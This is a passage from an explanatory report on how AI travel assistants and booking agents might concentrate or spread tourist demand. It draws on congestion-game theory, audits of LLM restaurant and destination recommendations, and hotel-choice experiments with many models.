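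The researchers tested the capped version in a randomized trial in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Of the 444 students who received recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended program. In the control group of 822, 10.5% applied to a program the method would have recommended to them. No program turned away a student to whom the researchers had recommended it. A group of 444 is too small to show how well the caps would work across a whole city, so the evidence on that comes from simulation. New York's advisers also had unusually good data, because they knew how many places each program had and could simulate the entire match. A travel assistant has no comparable figure for how many visitors a street can hold.

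Users must also be willing to follow the advice. In the old-town example, the 750 people the assistant sends elsewhere would each gain 2.5 by ignoring it. Carissimo and colleagues cite a general result that in large congestion games, recommendations cannot improve on the selfish equilibrium if players are self-interested and fully informed. They doubt that this describes real drivers. In their simulations, the software agents were still learning, and a recommender steered them close to the best overall outcome.

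An adviser has more influence if it knows something its users don't. Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim's *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* gives an example with 1,000 drivers and two roads. A clear road takes *x*/1,000 hours when *x* drivers use it, and a road with an accident takes a full hour. If each road has an accident half the time, drivers who don't know where the accidents are split evenly and take 45 minutes on average. If an app shows each of them the faster road, the average rises to 52.5 minutes, because everyone takes the clear road when there is only one. The app could bring the average back to 45 minutes by assigning drivers to roads at random, and they would have no reason to disobey.

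Such influence has limits. When there are two options and costs rise linearly with use, Vasserman and colleagues show that the best advice people would willingly follow keeps total cost within 8/7 of the minimum, compared with 4/3 when fully informed people choose selfishly. As the number of options grows, the adviser's guaranteed advantage shrinks toward zero. The old-town example matches their worst case for two options. If visitors knew that one of two districts was the old town but not which one, they would have a reason to do the opposite of what the assistant advised unless it sent 500 to each.

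The assistant would also need most visitors to follow its advice. If 600 of the 1,000 visitors don't use it but can see how busy the old town is, they will fill it to 500 whatever the assistant tells the other 400. It can keep the number at 250 only if at least 750 visitors follow its advice. With exactly 750, it would have to send all of them elsewhere and leave the old town to the 250 who don't use it. Judging by Deloitte's figures, the share of travellers who act on AI advice is still far below three quarters.

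Few companies would want to do that to their customers. Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues, in *Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks*, model navigation companies that compete for drivers and find that each does best by giving every user all its information for free. A single platform can therefore produce less congestion than several rivals, contrary to the usual argument for competition. But a monopolist might not choose the best policy for society either. If it makes its money from advertising, it may want its users' journeys to be better than everyone else's by as much as possible, and it can widen that gap by making non-users' journeys worse. Travel assistants have rivals too, and travellers who use AI tend to use more than one tool, so if one assistant steered a visitor away from the old town, the visitor could easily ask another.

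### Sending some people to the untried restaurant

An adviser that always recommends the best option it knows of may never discover a better one. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, use TripAdvisor as their main example. Its users rely on earlier visitors' reports and write reports for later ones, so recommending only what looks best now can leave the site with too little information to advise later visitors well.

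Their numerical example has two restaurants. The first is worth between −1 and 5, with every value equally likely, and the second between −5 and 5. The first visitor chooses the first restaurant because its average is 2 and the other's is 0. If the site publishes the result, the second visitor tries the other restaurant only if the first turned out to be worth less than 0. If it was worth 2, every later visitor chooses it too, and nobody learns whether the second restaurant is better, although there is a 30% chance that it is.

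The site can do better by keeping the result secret. It recommends the second restaurant to the second visitor whenever the first was worth 1 or less. That visitor knows the policy but not the result. When the site recommends the second restaurant, the first is worth 0 on average, the same as the second, so following the advice is reasonable. If the first restaurant was worth between 1 and about 3.2, the third visitor tests the second restaurant, and if the first was worth more, the fourth visitor does. Everyone afterwards gets the better of the two. The number of testers stays limited however many visitors come, so the average loss per visitor shrinks toward zero. Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a new product and find that the best system recommends it to some users more favourably than the evidence supports. It rarely does this at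 launch, does it more often later, and stops if the product looks bad enough.

The obvious objection is that some people get worse advice so that others get better advice. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) note in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* that a user who explores typically bears all the harm of a bad choice, while many later users share the benefit. In the restaurant example, if the first restaurant was worth 4, the site sends the fourth visitor to one worth 0 on average.

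Kremer and colleagues can answer that, given what each visitor knows, following the advice is on average at least as good as ignoring it. But this is true only because the site withholds what it knows, and someone who asks for the best place to have dinner hasn't clearly agreed to test a restaurant. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to spot, because a diner who has a disappointing meal can't tell whether the site recommended the restaurant as a test or to make a sale. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) identifies conditions under which a monopolist makes personalized recommendations that reduce welfare.

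Testing does not by itself spread visitors out, either. Once the site knows which restaurant is better, it sends everyone there. This does no harm in the model because restaurants never fill up. A limit on old-town visitors would have to continue every day, and it would treat people differently. People sent elsewhere would get an afternoon worth 5 instead of 7.5, but 5 is also what everyone gets when the assistant names each person's best current option.

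## Audits of what AI assistants recommend to travellers

The ten-district example assumed that an assistant gives everyone the same answer. Researchers can test this by auditing assistants, often by posing as different kinds of traveller. Most audits of city and sight recommendations date from 2025 and tested models that have since been replaced. Audits of restaurant recommendations are newer, much larger and more directly relevant to what could happen to a street.

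### Famous cities and quiet alternatives

Mellors (2025), in *ChatGPT and the tourist trail*, held 50 conversations with ChatGPT (version 4.0, according to the paper), each with 20 to 25 prompts. When asked general questions about interesting destinations, ChatGPT usually suggested cities such as Paris, Rome and New York. It suggested Tbilisi, Medellín and Porto when the question included a phrase like "off the beaten path". For sustainable travel in the Mediterranean, it often suggested Santorini and Dubrovnik, both well-known cases of overtourism. Mellors gives no counts and admits that all the questions were leading in some way, so the study can describe a tendency but can't measure how strong it is.

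In *The Algorithm Effect*, Drápela counted how often AI models recommended each attraction. In March 2025, 84 volunteers in a university classroom asked five models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Mistral Large 2) what to visit in five Czech tourist regions. GPT-4o recommended Charles Bridge in Prague and the mountain Sněžka in the Krkonoše range to all 84 volunteers.

It would be odd to advise a visitor to Prague without mentioning Charles Bridge, so the volunteers' other question, about places that are "not so crowded", is a better test of whether GPT-4o sends people to the same places. For Prague, it recommended the old fortress of Vyšehrad to 75 of the 84 volunteers, although it had also listed the fortress as a main sight for 81 of them. For Bohemian Paradise, an area known for its sandstone rocks, it recommended the same group of rocks, Příhrazské skály, to 65 volunteers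 (77%). These answers varied more than the lists of main sights, but a quiet place recommended to 77% of the people who ask may become crowded. The suggestions of quiet places were also less reliable, as about 12% of them did not exist, compared with 3% of the main sights.

Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro for a less popular city made almost no difference to the popularity of its recommendations in a test described in *SynthTRIPs* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the model access to web search and told it to recommend cities from a list of 200 in Europe, which they had sorted into three levels of popularity by number of Tripadvisor reviews. On average, 79% of the recommended cities were in the most popular group. When the request specified a less popular city, the figure was 77%. For example, Gemini recommended Budapest and Prague in response to a request for a less-visited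 city with historical sites and museums for a trip in July.

Random picks would have scored about 59%, because that share of the cities on the list was in the most popular group, so the 79% is less bad than it sounds. The drop of only two points is harder to justify. Still, the cities in the database that met the July request included Syktyvkar in Russia and Malatya in Turkey, and the model may have given the request for museums more weight than the request for quiet. Banerjee and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

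The oldest model, Google's PaLM 2 (released in 2023), gave the narrowest range of answers. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 answers to seven questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The answers left out eight of 22 world regions, including the Caribbean, Central Asia, and Central, Eastern and Western Africa. London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe, and Paris for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. But the questions gave no budget, season or starting point, and many people would also recommend Paris to a stranger if they knew only that the stranger liked art.

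Recommendations varied more when the questions contained more detail. In *Destination (Un)Known*, Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025) wrote 216 traveller profiles that combined eight home countries, three ages, three gender identities and three interests, and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for five destinations at a time. Half of the cities that GPT-4o suggested, and 58% of DeepSeek's, were outside the market research firm Euromonitor's list of the world's top 100 city destinations. When the researchers asked for five more places, over 90% of the suggestions were new. The answers look more conventional when counted by country. GPT-4o recommended Japan 192 times for the 216 profiles and DeepSeek did so 166 times, more often than either recommended any other country.

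Euromonitor's list is at least an independent benchmark, but it ranks cities without giving their share of all trips. An assistant that sends half its users to cities outside the top 100 spreads visitors out if 30% of real city trips go to those cities, but concentrates them if 70% do.

Counts from 2026 cover newer systems but come from weaker sources. The travel news site Argophilia reports on a study by Tharro, which put 520 Mediterranean holiday scenarios to two AI platforms. Greece appeared in 94% of the answers, Italy in 88% and Spain in 87%, and these three countries made up 77% of the destinations named first. France appeared in only 37% and Turkey in 34%, although both receive more foreign visitors than Greece, so the answers did not simply follow visitor numbers. *Honeymoon Destinations Index 2.0* (2026), by the public relations firm 5WPR, found much less agreement on honeymoons.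 It counted 288 answers from four assistants, and Italy, the most frequent destination, appeared in 34% of them, too few to make it a clear leader. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since there are fewer countries to choose from for a Mediterranean holiday than for a honeymoon anywhere in the world.

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour what is already popular beyond what users' tastes justify. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) attributes this bias to the abundance of web text about famous attractions. The paper argues that generative AI alone is unlikely to correct the bias, and recommends adding diversification methods developed for older recommenders.

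### Most restaurants never come up

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, audited restaurant recommendations in 304 neighborhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They created 320 user profiles by combining eight age groups, five income levels, two sexes and four kinds of residence, from local resident to tourist. For every profile in every neighborhood, they asked three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two recent ones (GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for ten restaurants each within five kilometres. They then repeated the queries with a list of real venues for the models to choose from, making nearly a million queries in total.

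The never-recommended rate is the share of real venues in an area that no query in an audit brings up. When the models had no list to choose from, the rate averaged 94.2%, so a model typically named about one in 17 of the venues around a neighborhood, even after answering for all 320 profiles.

Newer models mention a larger share of venues. GPT-4o-mini mentioned 2.3% of venues at least once, and GPT-6 Luna mentioned 8.9%. Between the two Gemini models, the share rose from 4.7% to 9.6%. Fewer invented names can explain only a little of this increase, since the share of GPT's names that matched a real venue rose only from 65% to 76%. Most of the increase must have come from a wider range of names.

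When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna live web access, its never-recommended rate did not fall in any of the five cities and rose significantly in three. Perhaps a model that searches for the best restaurants in a neighborhood finds the same few articles each time, though the audit did not test this.

The 94.2% may be slightly too high because it depends on matching names. Chen and colleagues could not match 31% of the names to a real local venue and classed them as fabrications, but some may have been real restaurants under another spelling or a new name. Even if all of them had been real venues nearby, the share never recommended would still have been about 92%.

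*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), a second audit, studied greater Canggu and greater Ubud, two areas of Bali that are popular with remote workers and get much of their trade from tourists. Norly, a company that sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study, and it stands to gain if restaurant owners worry that assistants overlook them. Pitenin discloses this and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. Some results are also commercially inconvenient for Norly, such as the finding that a listing in the Foursquare database of places did not make a recommendation more likely.

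Pitenin first compiled a census of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars from Google's listings. The queries represented eight kinds of customer, including a remote worker who needs good wifi, a couple on a date and a group of friends hungry at 11 pm. For each kind of customer, Pitenin used the same six wordings in both areas, which made 96 queries. Over seven days, Pitenin repeatedly put them to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, all with web search, and collected 2,208 answers.

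85.6% of the venues never appeared in any of the four systems' recommendations. Obscurity explains only part of this, because the rate was still 72.6% among venues with at least 50 Google ratings. Checks of the unmatched names found only one that was probably invented, although about 12% of all mentions remained unresolved.

### How many would go unnamed by chance

A never-recommended rate means little without knowing how many venues would go unnamed anyway. Pitenin's answers contained 12,439 mentions of venues. Scattered at random over 4,776 venues, they would come to 2.6 per venue on average, and the share of venues with none would be

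e^(−12,439/4,776) ≈ 7%

This calculation slightly overstates how many venues random scattering would name, because the 85.6% counts only the 9,791 mentions that were recommendations Pitenin could match to a venue in the census. Scattering 9,791 recommendations at random would leave about 13% of venues unnamed. By either calculation, chance accounts for only a small part of the result.

Random recommendations would not suit travellers' needs, however, since a vegan has no use for a steakhouse. At the other extreme, the assistants could give the same fixed list every time a query was repeated. The real answers contained between four and five recommendations on average, so fixed lists of that length for the 96 queries could cover at most about 430 venues and would leave out at least 91%. The assistants actually left out 85.6%, which is much closer to that figure than to the share that random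 recommendations would leave out.

The result also depends on how many different things the researcher asks. Recommendations for eight kinds of customer would not require all 4,776 venues, and real visitors also ask about birthday cakes, football on television and breakfast near a particular hotel. A larger set of questions would probably have brought up more of the venues. Pitenin's 85.6% and Chen and colleagues' 94.2% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions, and because the first pools four systems while the second is an average for single models.

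The same caution applies within the American audit. With 320 profiles and ten names per answer, a model could name at most 3,200 venues around each neighborhood. If 5,000 venues were within range, even a model picking at random would have missed 53% of them.

The version with lists avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues drew 100 real venues for each neighborhood and told the model to pick ten for each profile. Over 320 rounds, random picks would have included nearly every venue on the list, while a model that ignored the profile and always picked the same ten would have left out 90%. The models left out 41.5%, so they passed over many venues for reasons other than not knowing about them. But changing the description of the user was enough to get them to recommend more than half of the list, so they were much less repetitive than the assistant in the ten-district example.

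### No single winner

The assistants in Pitenin's audit left out most venues but spread their recommendations across many of the others. The most recommended venue, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, received 1.9% of the recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%. Recommendations can be much more concentrated where a few places are famous. Pitenin cites a study by Spennemann in which a chatbot kept naming about five of Germany's roughly 2,000 Christmas markets.

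Recommendations in Bali look much more concentrated when venues that were never recommended are counted. The Gini coefficient was 0.67 among the 689 venues recommended at least once, but it rises to about 0.95 when the 4,087 venues with no recommendations are included.

A share of 1.9% is also large for one café, since an equal share would be 0.02%. If the café already gets ten times as many visits as the average venue, and 10% of all visits in the two areas start to follow the assistants' recommendations, its visits would rise by about 80%. A small café could not seat that many extra people, so some would go to neighbouring cafés, which would help those cafés but not make the street less busy.

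Random variation in the assistants' answers spreads travellers out a little. Pitenin compared answers to identical queries by dividing the number of venues on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of four venues that have two in common score 0.33. The average ranged from 0.22 for Claude, which Pitenin had limited to two searches per answer, to 0.45 for Gemini, and rewording the question lowered the overlap further. Two weeks later, the answers differed from the originals about as much as answers from the same week had differed from each other. The assistants therefore seem to choose partly at random from a fairly stable pool of venues. Chen and colleagues reduced this variation as far as the models allow, so ordinary users of the same models would probably see somewhat more venues than the audit counted.

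### Many reviews matter more than good ones

In both audits, the number of reviews predicted recommendations much better than the average rating did. Chen and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) in the logarithm of the number of Yelp reviews went with 39% higher odds that a model ever picked the venue from the list, compared with 2% for the same increase in rating. Busier and more expensive venues also had about 12% to 13% higher odds. All the factors together explained only a small part of why models picked one venue over another.

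Pitenin found that venues were more likely to appear in an answer if they had more reviews, a website, listed prices or mentions elsewhere on the web, while their rating made no detectable difference. Among venues that did appear, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. These are correlations, and a well-run restaurant may have a website, many reviews and other advantages that were not measured.

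Favouring places with many reviews can be good advice. If a restaurant has an average of 4.9 stars from ten reviews, a single one-star review pulls it down to about 4.5, whereas an average from 2,000 reviews barely moves. A cautious friend might also prefer the restaurant with 2,000. But reviews come from past customers, so favouring heavily reviewed places sends new customers where earlier ones went, and a good restaurant that opened last month has to build up reviews first. Reviews also stay online after a restaurant closes, and the assistants Pitenin tested recommended permanently closed venues 93 times.

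When Chen and colleagues changed a profile from local resident to tourist but kept the income the same, the models recommended venues that were farther away and more expensive. These venues also had fewer visitors and a clientele with a wider mix of incomes. The lower visitor numbers count against the fear that assistants send every tourist to the busiest restaurant in the neighborhood. But the higher prices suggest that tourists who follow the advice will spend more per meal than residents, which would make them more attractive customers.

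Some differences between profiles seem to reflect stereotypes as well as budgets. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that every user had the same fairly generous budget, the venues it recommended to the richest profiles cost about $13 more per transaction than those it recommended to the poorest.

### What 10% adoption could do to restaurants

Chen and colleagues also estimated how spending would shift if 10% of dining decisions in each neighborhood followed the models' recommendations. They took current visits from mobile phone location data and calculated the change for each venue as

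change in visits = 0.10 × (share of recommendations − share of current visits) × total visits

They then multiplied the change by the median amount customers spend there per transaction. The total number of visits stays the same, but total spending can rise because some venues charge more than others.

Suppose a neighborhood has 10,000 restaurant visits a week. Three of its restaurants might fare like this:

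| Restaurant | Visits now | Share of recommendations | Visits at 10% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of a burger chain | 300 | 0% | 270 |
| Trattoria that the models name | 40 | 3% | 66 |
| Trattoria that they never name | 40 | 0% | 36 |

In the projection, the average independent restaurant gains about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's loses about $42,400 and the average Chick-fil-A about $35,800. By type, the average seafood restaurant and the average bar each gain more than $20,000, and the average fast-food outlet loses about $13,500.

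As money moves from the biggest chains to small businesses, spending could become less concentrated by brand but more concentrated among independents. Under this formula, every venue that never appears in the models' answers loses exactly 10% of its visits, whether it is a McDonald's or a family trattoria. In the example, the two trattorias gain an average of 11 visits each, but one gains 26 and the other loses 4. The average gain for independent restaurants can likewise combine gains for some with losses for others.

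The effect on a street's character is also mixed. Having fewer burger chains and more trattorias would make the street more distinctive, but it would lose that distinctiveness if similar trattorias opened everywhere.

The projection probably overstates how much of the loss would fall on fast food. It assumes that people who follow an assistant's recommendation would otherwise have eaten wherever everyone else does, including at McDonald's. But someone who asks an assistant for a restaurant has probably already decided on a sit-down meal. If so, the trattoria it recommends would take most of its extra customers from other sit-down restaurants, and fast-food chains would lose few. The projection also gives all 320 profiles equal weight, so children with rich parents and 80-year-old tourists count as much as the people who make up most of restaurants' customers.

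Deloitte's figures don't support treating 10% as a forecast, because they count travellers who have acted on AI advice at least once, which is far less than following it for one meal in ten. Residents also eat in these neighborhoods all year. Because the formula is linear, 1% adoption would produce a tenth of the changes, or about $1,400 a year for the average independent restaurant. A restaurant that the models recommend often would still gain several times that amount.

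### The missing comparison

Audits measure only exposure, and their questions contain less detail than real ones. Chen and colleagues' profiles give only age, sex, income and place of residence. A real user might add that the family ate Thai food yesterday, that the hotel is by the station and that one child is allergic to nuts, and the assistant may remember earlier conversations. Such details could spread travellers across many more restaurants, or the assistant could keep recommending the same well-reviewed ones. Both restaurant audits also used the models' programming interfaces (APIs), whereas the apps that travellers use may add maps, location data or other features that change the answer.

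A more basic problem with the audits is that popular places are often good recommendations. Most first-time visitors to Paris would be disappointed if an assistant left out the Louvre. The audits have no data on what visitors would have enjoyed most, so they can't show that such a recommendation is biased. The crowd at the Louvre is the same size whether or not it is.

Researchers would have to compare assistants with what travellers used before to show that assistants make concentration worse. A printed guidebook gives every reader the same list, and a search engine shows many people nearly the same first page. Pitenin cites two studies that suggest a possible advantage for AI. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI-written summaries changed more between repeated searches than the ordinary results they displaced. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that a recommender built on a language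 model was less biased toward popular items than a standard older method. Neither study measured where visitors went, but they make it unsafe to assume that the older sources were more varied.

A fair test would use real questions from travellers to compare recommendations from an assistant, a map app, a search engine and a current guidebook. Researchers would take the same number of recommendations from each source, then count the different venues and calculate the share of recommendations that go to the top 25. They would then compare these figures with actual visits. If visits are already more concentrated than an assistant's recommendations, people who follow it will spread out, even if it leaves out many restaurants. Chen and colleagues have the visit data for part of this comparison, but they report their projection by brand and type of food, so it is unclear whether visits overall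 would become more or less concentrated.

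## Choice experiments with booking agents

A booking agent's preferences affect demand more directly than an assistant's suggestions do, because most people will probably approve what the agent picks. Suppose an assistant suggests the same hotel to 1,000 people and 30% book it, giving the hotel 300 bookings. If an agent picks that hotel for the same 1,000 people and 90% approve, the hotel gets 900.

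Most requests leave plenty of room for a model's own preferences. Dozens of hotels may fit a request for a room in Manhattan under $300 with free cancellation, and the user hasn't said how to choose among them. Researchers can find out what determines a model's choice by giving it many sets of hotels and comparing the ones it books with the ones it passes over.

### What 28 models booked in New York

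In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) put 3,600 hotel choices to 28 language models from eight companies. The hotels were 179 real properties in New York City, rated one to five stars and priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half of the choices offered two hotels and half offered three. Each time a hotel appeared, Kireyev drew a new price from its real range. The models saw every choice twice, with the hotels in a different order.

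Five models, all small and with downloadable weights, chose the earlier-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. A company that booked rooms with one of them would leave the decision to whoever orders the listings. If a booking site listed the same hotel first for everyone, nearly all of the agent's bookings would go there.

For the other 23 models, Kireyev used a logit model, a standard method in economics for working out what people value from what they choose. It gives each hotel a score by adding up weighted features such as price, stars and reviews. The bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring hotel is to win:

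probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two rooms have equal scores, the model has a 50% chance of choosing either one. Its chance of choosing the higher-scoring room is 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when the gap is 3. The weights in the score are those that best fit the model's choices. In one version, the price part of the score is a weight times the logarithm of the price. That weight was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If two rooms are identical except that one costs 10% more, GPT-5.4 should take the cheaper one about 66% of the time and the Qwen model about 51%.

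Because of such differences, the mean booked price on identical two-hotel tasks ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. Closely related models also differed. GPT-5.4's choices implied that one more point on a ten-point review scale was worth about $107 a night, while the figure for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, was $500. In the studies of human travellers that Kireyev collected, a point was worth about $61 or less. One plausible reason for the gap is that the models weren't spending their own money.

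The dollar figures also depend on the instructions. When Kireyev told six models to book for a value-conscious client, the willingness to pay for quality implied by their choices rose for all six. Letting Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before it answered cut the implied value of a review point from $1,020 to $147. A company could therefore change what its agent books by editing a sentence that users never see.

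Eleven of the 23 usable models preferred all five hotel chains in the test to comparable independent hotels. When Kireyev controlled for neighborhood, the number fell to seven. The largest preference was GPT-5.4's for Wyndham, whose hotels had almost nine times the odds of being chosen that a comparable independent had, or 3.4 times with neighborhood controlled. The drop suggests that part of the apparent preference for chains was a preference for the areas where chains have their hotels. Location may matter more than brand for crowding, because an agent that favors certain areas concentrates guests there whichever hotel it books.

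### Ratings, prices and a green label

The effects of real hotels' features are hard to separate because, for example, famous brands often have good locations. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, avoided this problem by offering models five invented hotels in each task. They set the rating, price and other features at random, so only the rating could explain why models chose highly rated hotels more often, if they did. In the main experiment, twelve models made 3,024 choices each. Two of the three researchers work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that provided the computing resources, but the team fixed its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

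A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. The average chance was 20%, so the rating effects imply that models chose top-rated hotels about 38% of the time and bottom-rated ones about 6%. An eco-certificate added 11.6 points, and having 2,100 reviews instead of 45 added 8.3.

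Belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chance of selection by 1.8 points, which seems to contradict PriceBench. But the invented hotels had neutral names, and those in a chain were described only as belonging to a major international one. Kireyev used real names, so the models could draw on what they had learned about Wyndham or Hilton. The models may favour particular brands without favouring chains in general.

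Position in the list mattered little for most models. On average, being listed first was worth about $12 a night, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash it raised the chance of selection by about 26 percentage points. The models' stated reasons almost never included position, so a user who read the explanation before approving a booking would usually not learn that position had affected the choice.

The most worrying result for crowding is how consistently the models chose. Baig and colleagues gave eleven of the models the same 108 sets of hotels five times each, at a setting that lets answers vary at random. For every set, eight models chose the same hotel all five times. The assistants in Pitenin's Bali audit varied much more, perhaps because they searched the web afresh and had thousands of venues to choose from. An agent that works from a fixed shortlist may therefore come close to the assistant in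 the ten-district example, which gives everyone the same answer. More capable models may come closer still, since Kireyev found that they chose more consistently.

Differences between users would counteract some of this. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, an eco-certificate was worth $65 a night when the request came from a couple who cared about sustainability and $37 when it came from a family on a budget. But an agent can account for such differences only if it has information about them.

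### The first offer to arrive

Booking agents may soon have to negotiate with agents that work for hotels and restaurants. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents and pay for orders. They tested it with contractors and Mexican restaurants.

The order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices, but agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, and many hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

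The bias toward the first reply can concentrate demand if the same businesses usually answer first. If reply times vary at random, the bias spreads customers among similar businesses. But if one hotel chain has the fastest system, it could win most of the bookings from agents that contact it. A guesthouse owner who answers messages between breakfast and check-in would lose those bookings even with a better room at a lower price.

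When searches returned 100 results instead of three, most models still contacted only a few businesses, and the customers' total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing.

### Do different models choose alike?

In the ten-district example, dividing the assistant's followers among five districts cut the peak from 190 visitors to 110. Five equally popular agents with different favourites would have the same effect. The evidence on whether agents do disagree is mixed:

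| Study | What it compared | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Restaurants that all five models overlooked | 18.8% | 2.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Restaurants that all five models recommended at least once | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| Pitenin | Venues shared by two assistants' top 20s | 10 to 14 | Fewer than 1 |
| Kireyev | Correlation between two models' tastes in hotel brands | 0.08 within a company, 0.09 across companies | 0 |

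Pitenin reports the overlap as a Jaccard index, the ratio of shared to total venues also used for repeated queries. It ranged from 0.33 for Perplexity and OpenAI to 0.54 for OpenAI and Claude. Pitenin describes this as low agreement, and 15 venues did make only one assistant's top 20, while eight made all four. But the overlap is high compared with chance. Each pair of assistants shared at least ten venues, while two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 689 venues that the assistants recommended would share fewer than one on average.

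The models agree much less on brands. Their brand correlations are close to zero, even between models made by the same company, so knowing which chains one model favours barely helps predict which chains another favours. Upgrading an agent to a newer model could therefore move bookings from one chain to another as much as switching to a rival's agent would, and it could do so for all of the agent's users on the same day.

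Models mostly respond to price and ratings in the same way. All twelve models tested by Baig and colleagues favoured cheaper and better-rated hotels. But models can still choose differently when the cheaper hotel has a lower rating. One of Kireyev's tasks offered a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen for $148, with a review score of 8.0, and a four-star hotel in Times Square for $281, with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini and two others chose the more expensive one.

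### Agreement without copying

The chance figures for the restaurant audit are based on the assumption that a given model is equally likely to overlook any restaurant. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show why such assumptions matter. They studied models that answer test questions and found that much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once they allowed some questions to be harder than others, because models can all fail a hard question without having anything else in common.

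Restaurants differ in a similar way. Suppose each of the five models overlooks half of them 80% of the time, because they are unremarkable, and the other half 10% of the time, but the models otherwise choose independently. Each model then overlooks 45% of restaurants on average. If every restaurant had the same 45% chance of being overlooked, all five models would overlook about 2% of restaurants (0.45⁵ ≈ 0.02). Because the chances differ, all five overlook about 16% (0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.16). That is not far from the 18.8% that Chen and colleagues found, so their result doesn't show that the models share anything beyond a sense of which restaurants are worth recommending.

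The reason the five models agree makes no difference to the owner of an overlooked restaurant, who will get no customers from any of them, but it matters to a city or company deciding what to do. If the models agree because the overlooked restaurants are dull, a wider choice of models will not help, and perhaps nothing should be done. If they agree because they were trained on the same travel articles, better data on small restaurants might help.

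Research on model errors has the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Jo and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that accounting for how hard the questions were removed much of the correlation and sometimes made it slightly negative. They also warn that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because if all the models in a sample are alike, the questions they all fail look hard.

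Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where an applicant needs at least one firm to pick them, much as a hotel needs at least one booking agent to pick it. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had selected people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected.

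*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports strong correlations in forecasting too, from 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests shared training data and similar training on human feedback as possible causes. An event that surprises every forecaster will also push their errors in the same direction, even if they work independently.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent agents. This figure comes from the formula 10/(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, about 0.68. Choosing a hotel has no correct answer, so the figure does not apply directly to travel bookings. Still, ten travel sites that build their agents on the same model may offer travellers much less variety than they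 would expect from ten separate brands.

### Same shortlist, different favourites

Models can leave out the same places and still differ in which one they rank first, because selection and ranking can depend on different features. In Pitenin's audit, the number of reviews predicted which venues appeared, while ratings predicted only which came first.

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 hotels, 50 have thousands of reviews and frequent mentions in travel articles. Two agents search the web and find only those 50. One gives more weight to price and books a cheap hotel near the station, while the other gives more weight to reviews and books a boutique hotel by the river. Neither sends anyone to the other 950 hotels. A third agent with different tastes would pick another favourite from the same 50.

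Search is probably only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of real restaurants, and the models still tended to pass over the same ones. Some of the names may have been in the models' training data and affected their choices, a possibility Baig and colleagues ruled out in their own study by using invented hotels.

Disagreement between agents therefore protects a single hotel or café from a rush of visitors better than it protects a neighborhood. If most of the 50 well-known hotels are in two central districts, agents that disagree about every booking will still send their users to those districts. The agreement figures in the table don't measure this, because they count venues and brands, not the areas where guests go.

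### Full hotels and changing prices

Most of Kireyev's main results come from choices between two hotels, whereas a real search may return hundreds. A follow-up test gave five models 300 new tasks with five hotels each. The main preferences held, and preferences estimated from the two-hotel choices correctly predicted 42% to 52% of the bookings, compared with 20% for random guesses.

In both hotel experiments, a room was always available. Real hotels fill up, which limits the number of guests at any one of them, but the street is no less crowded if the guests who are turned away stay next door.

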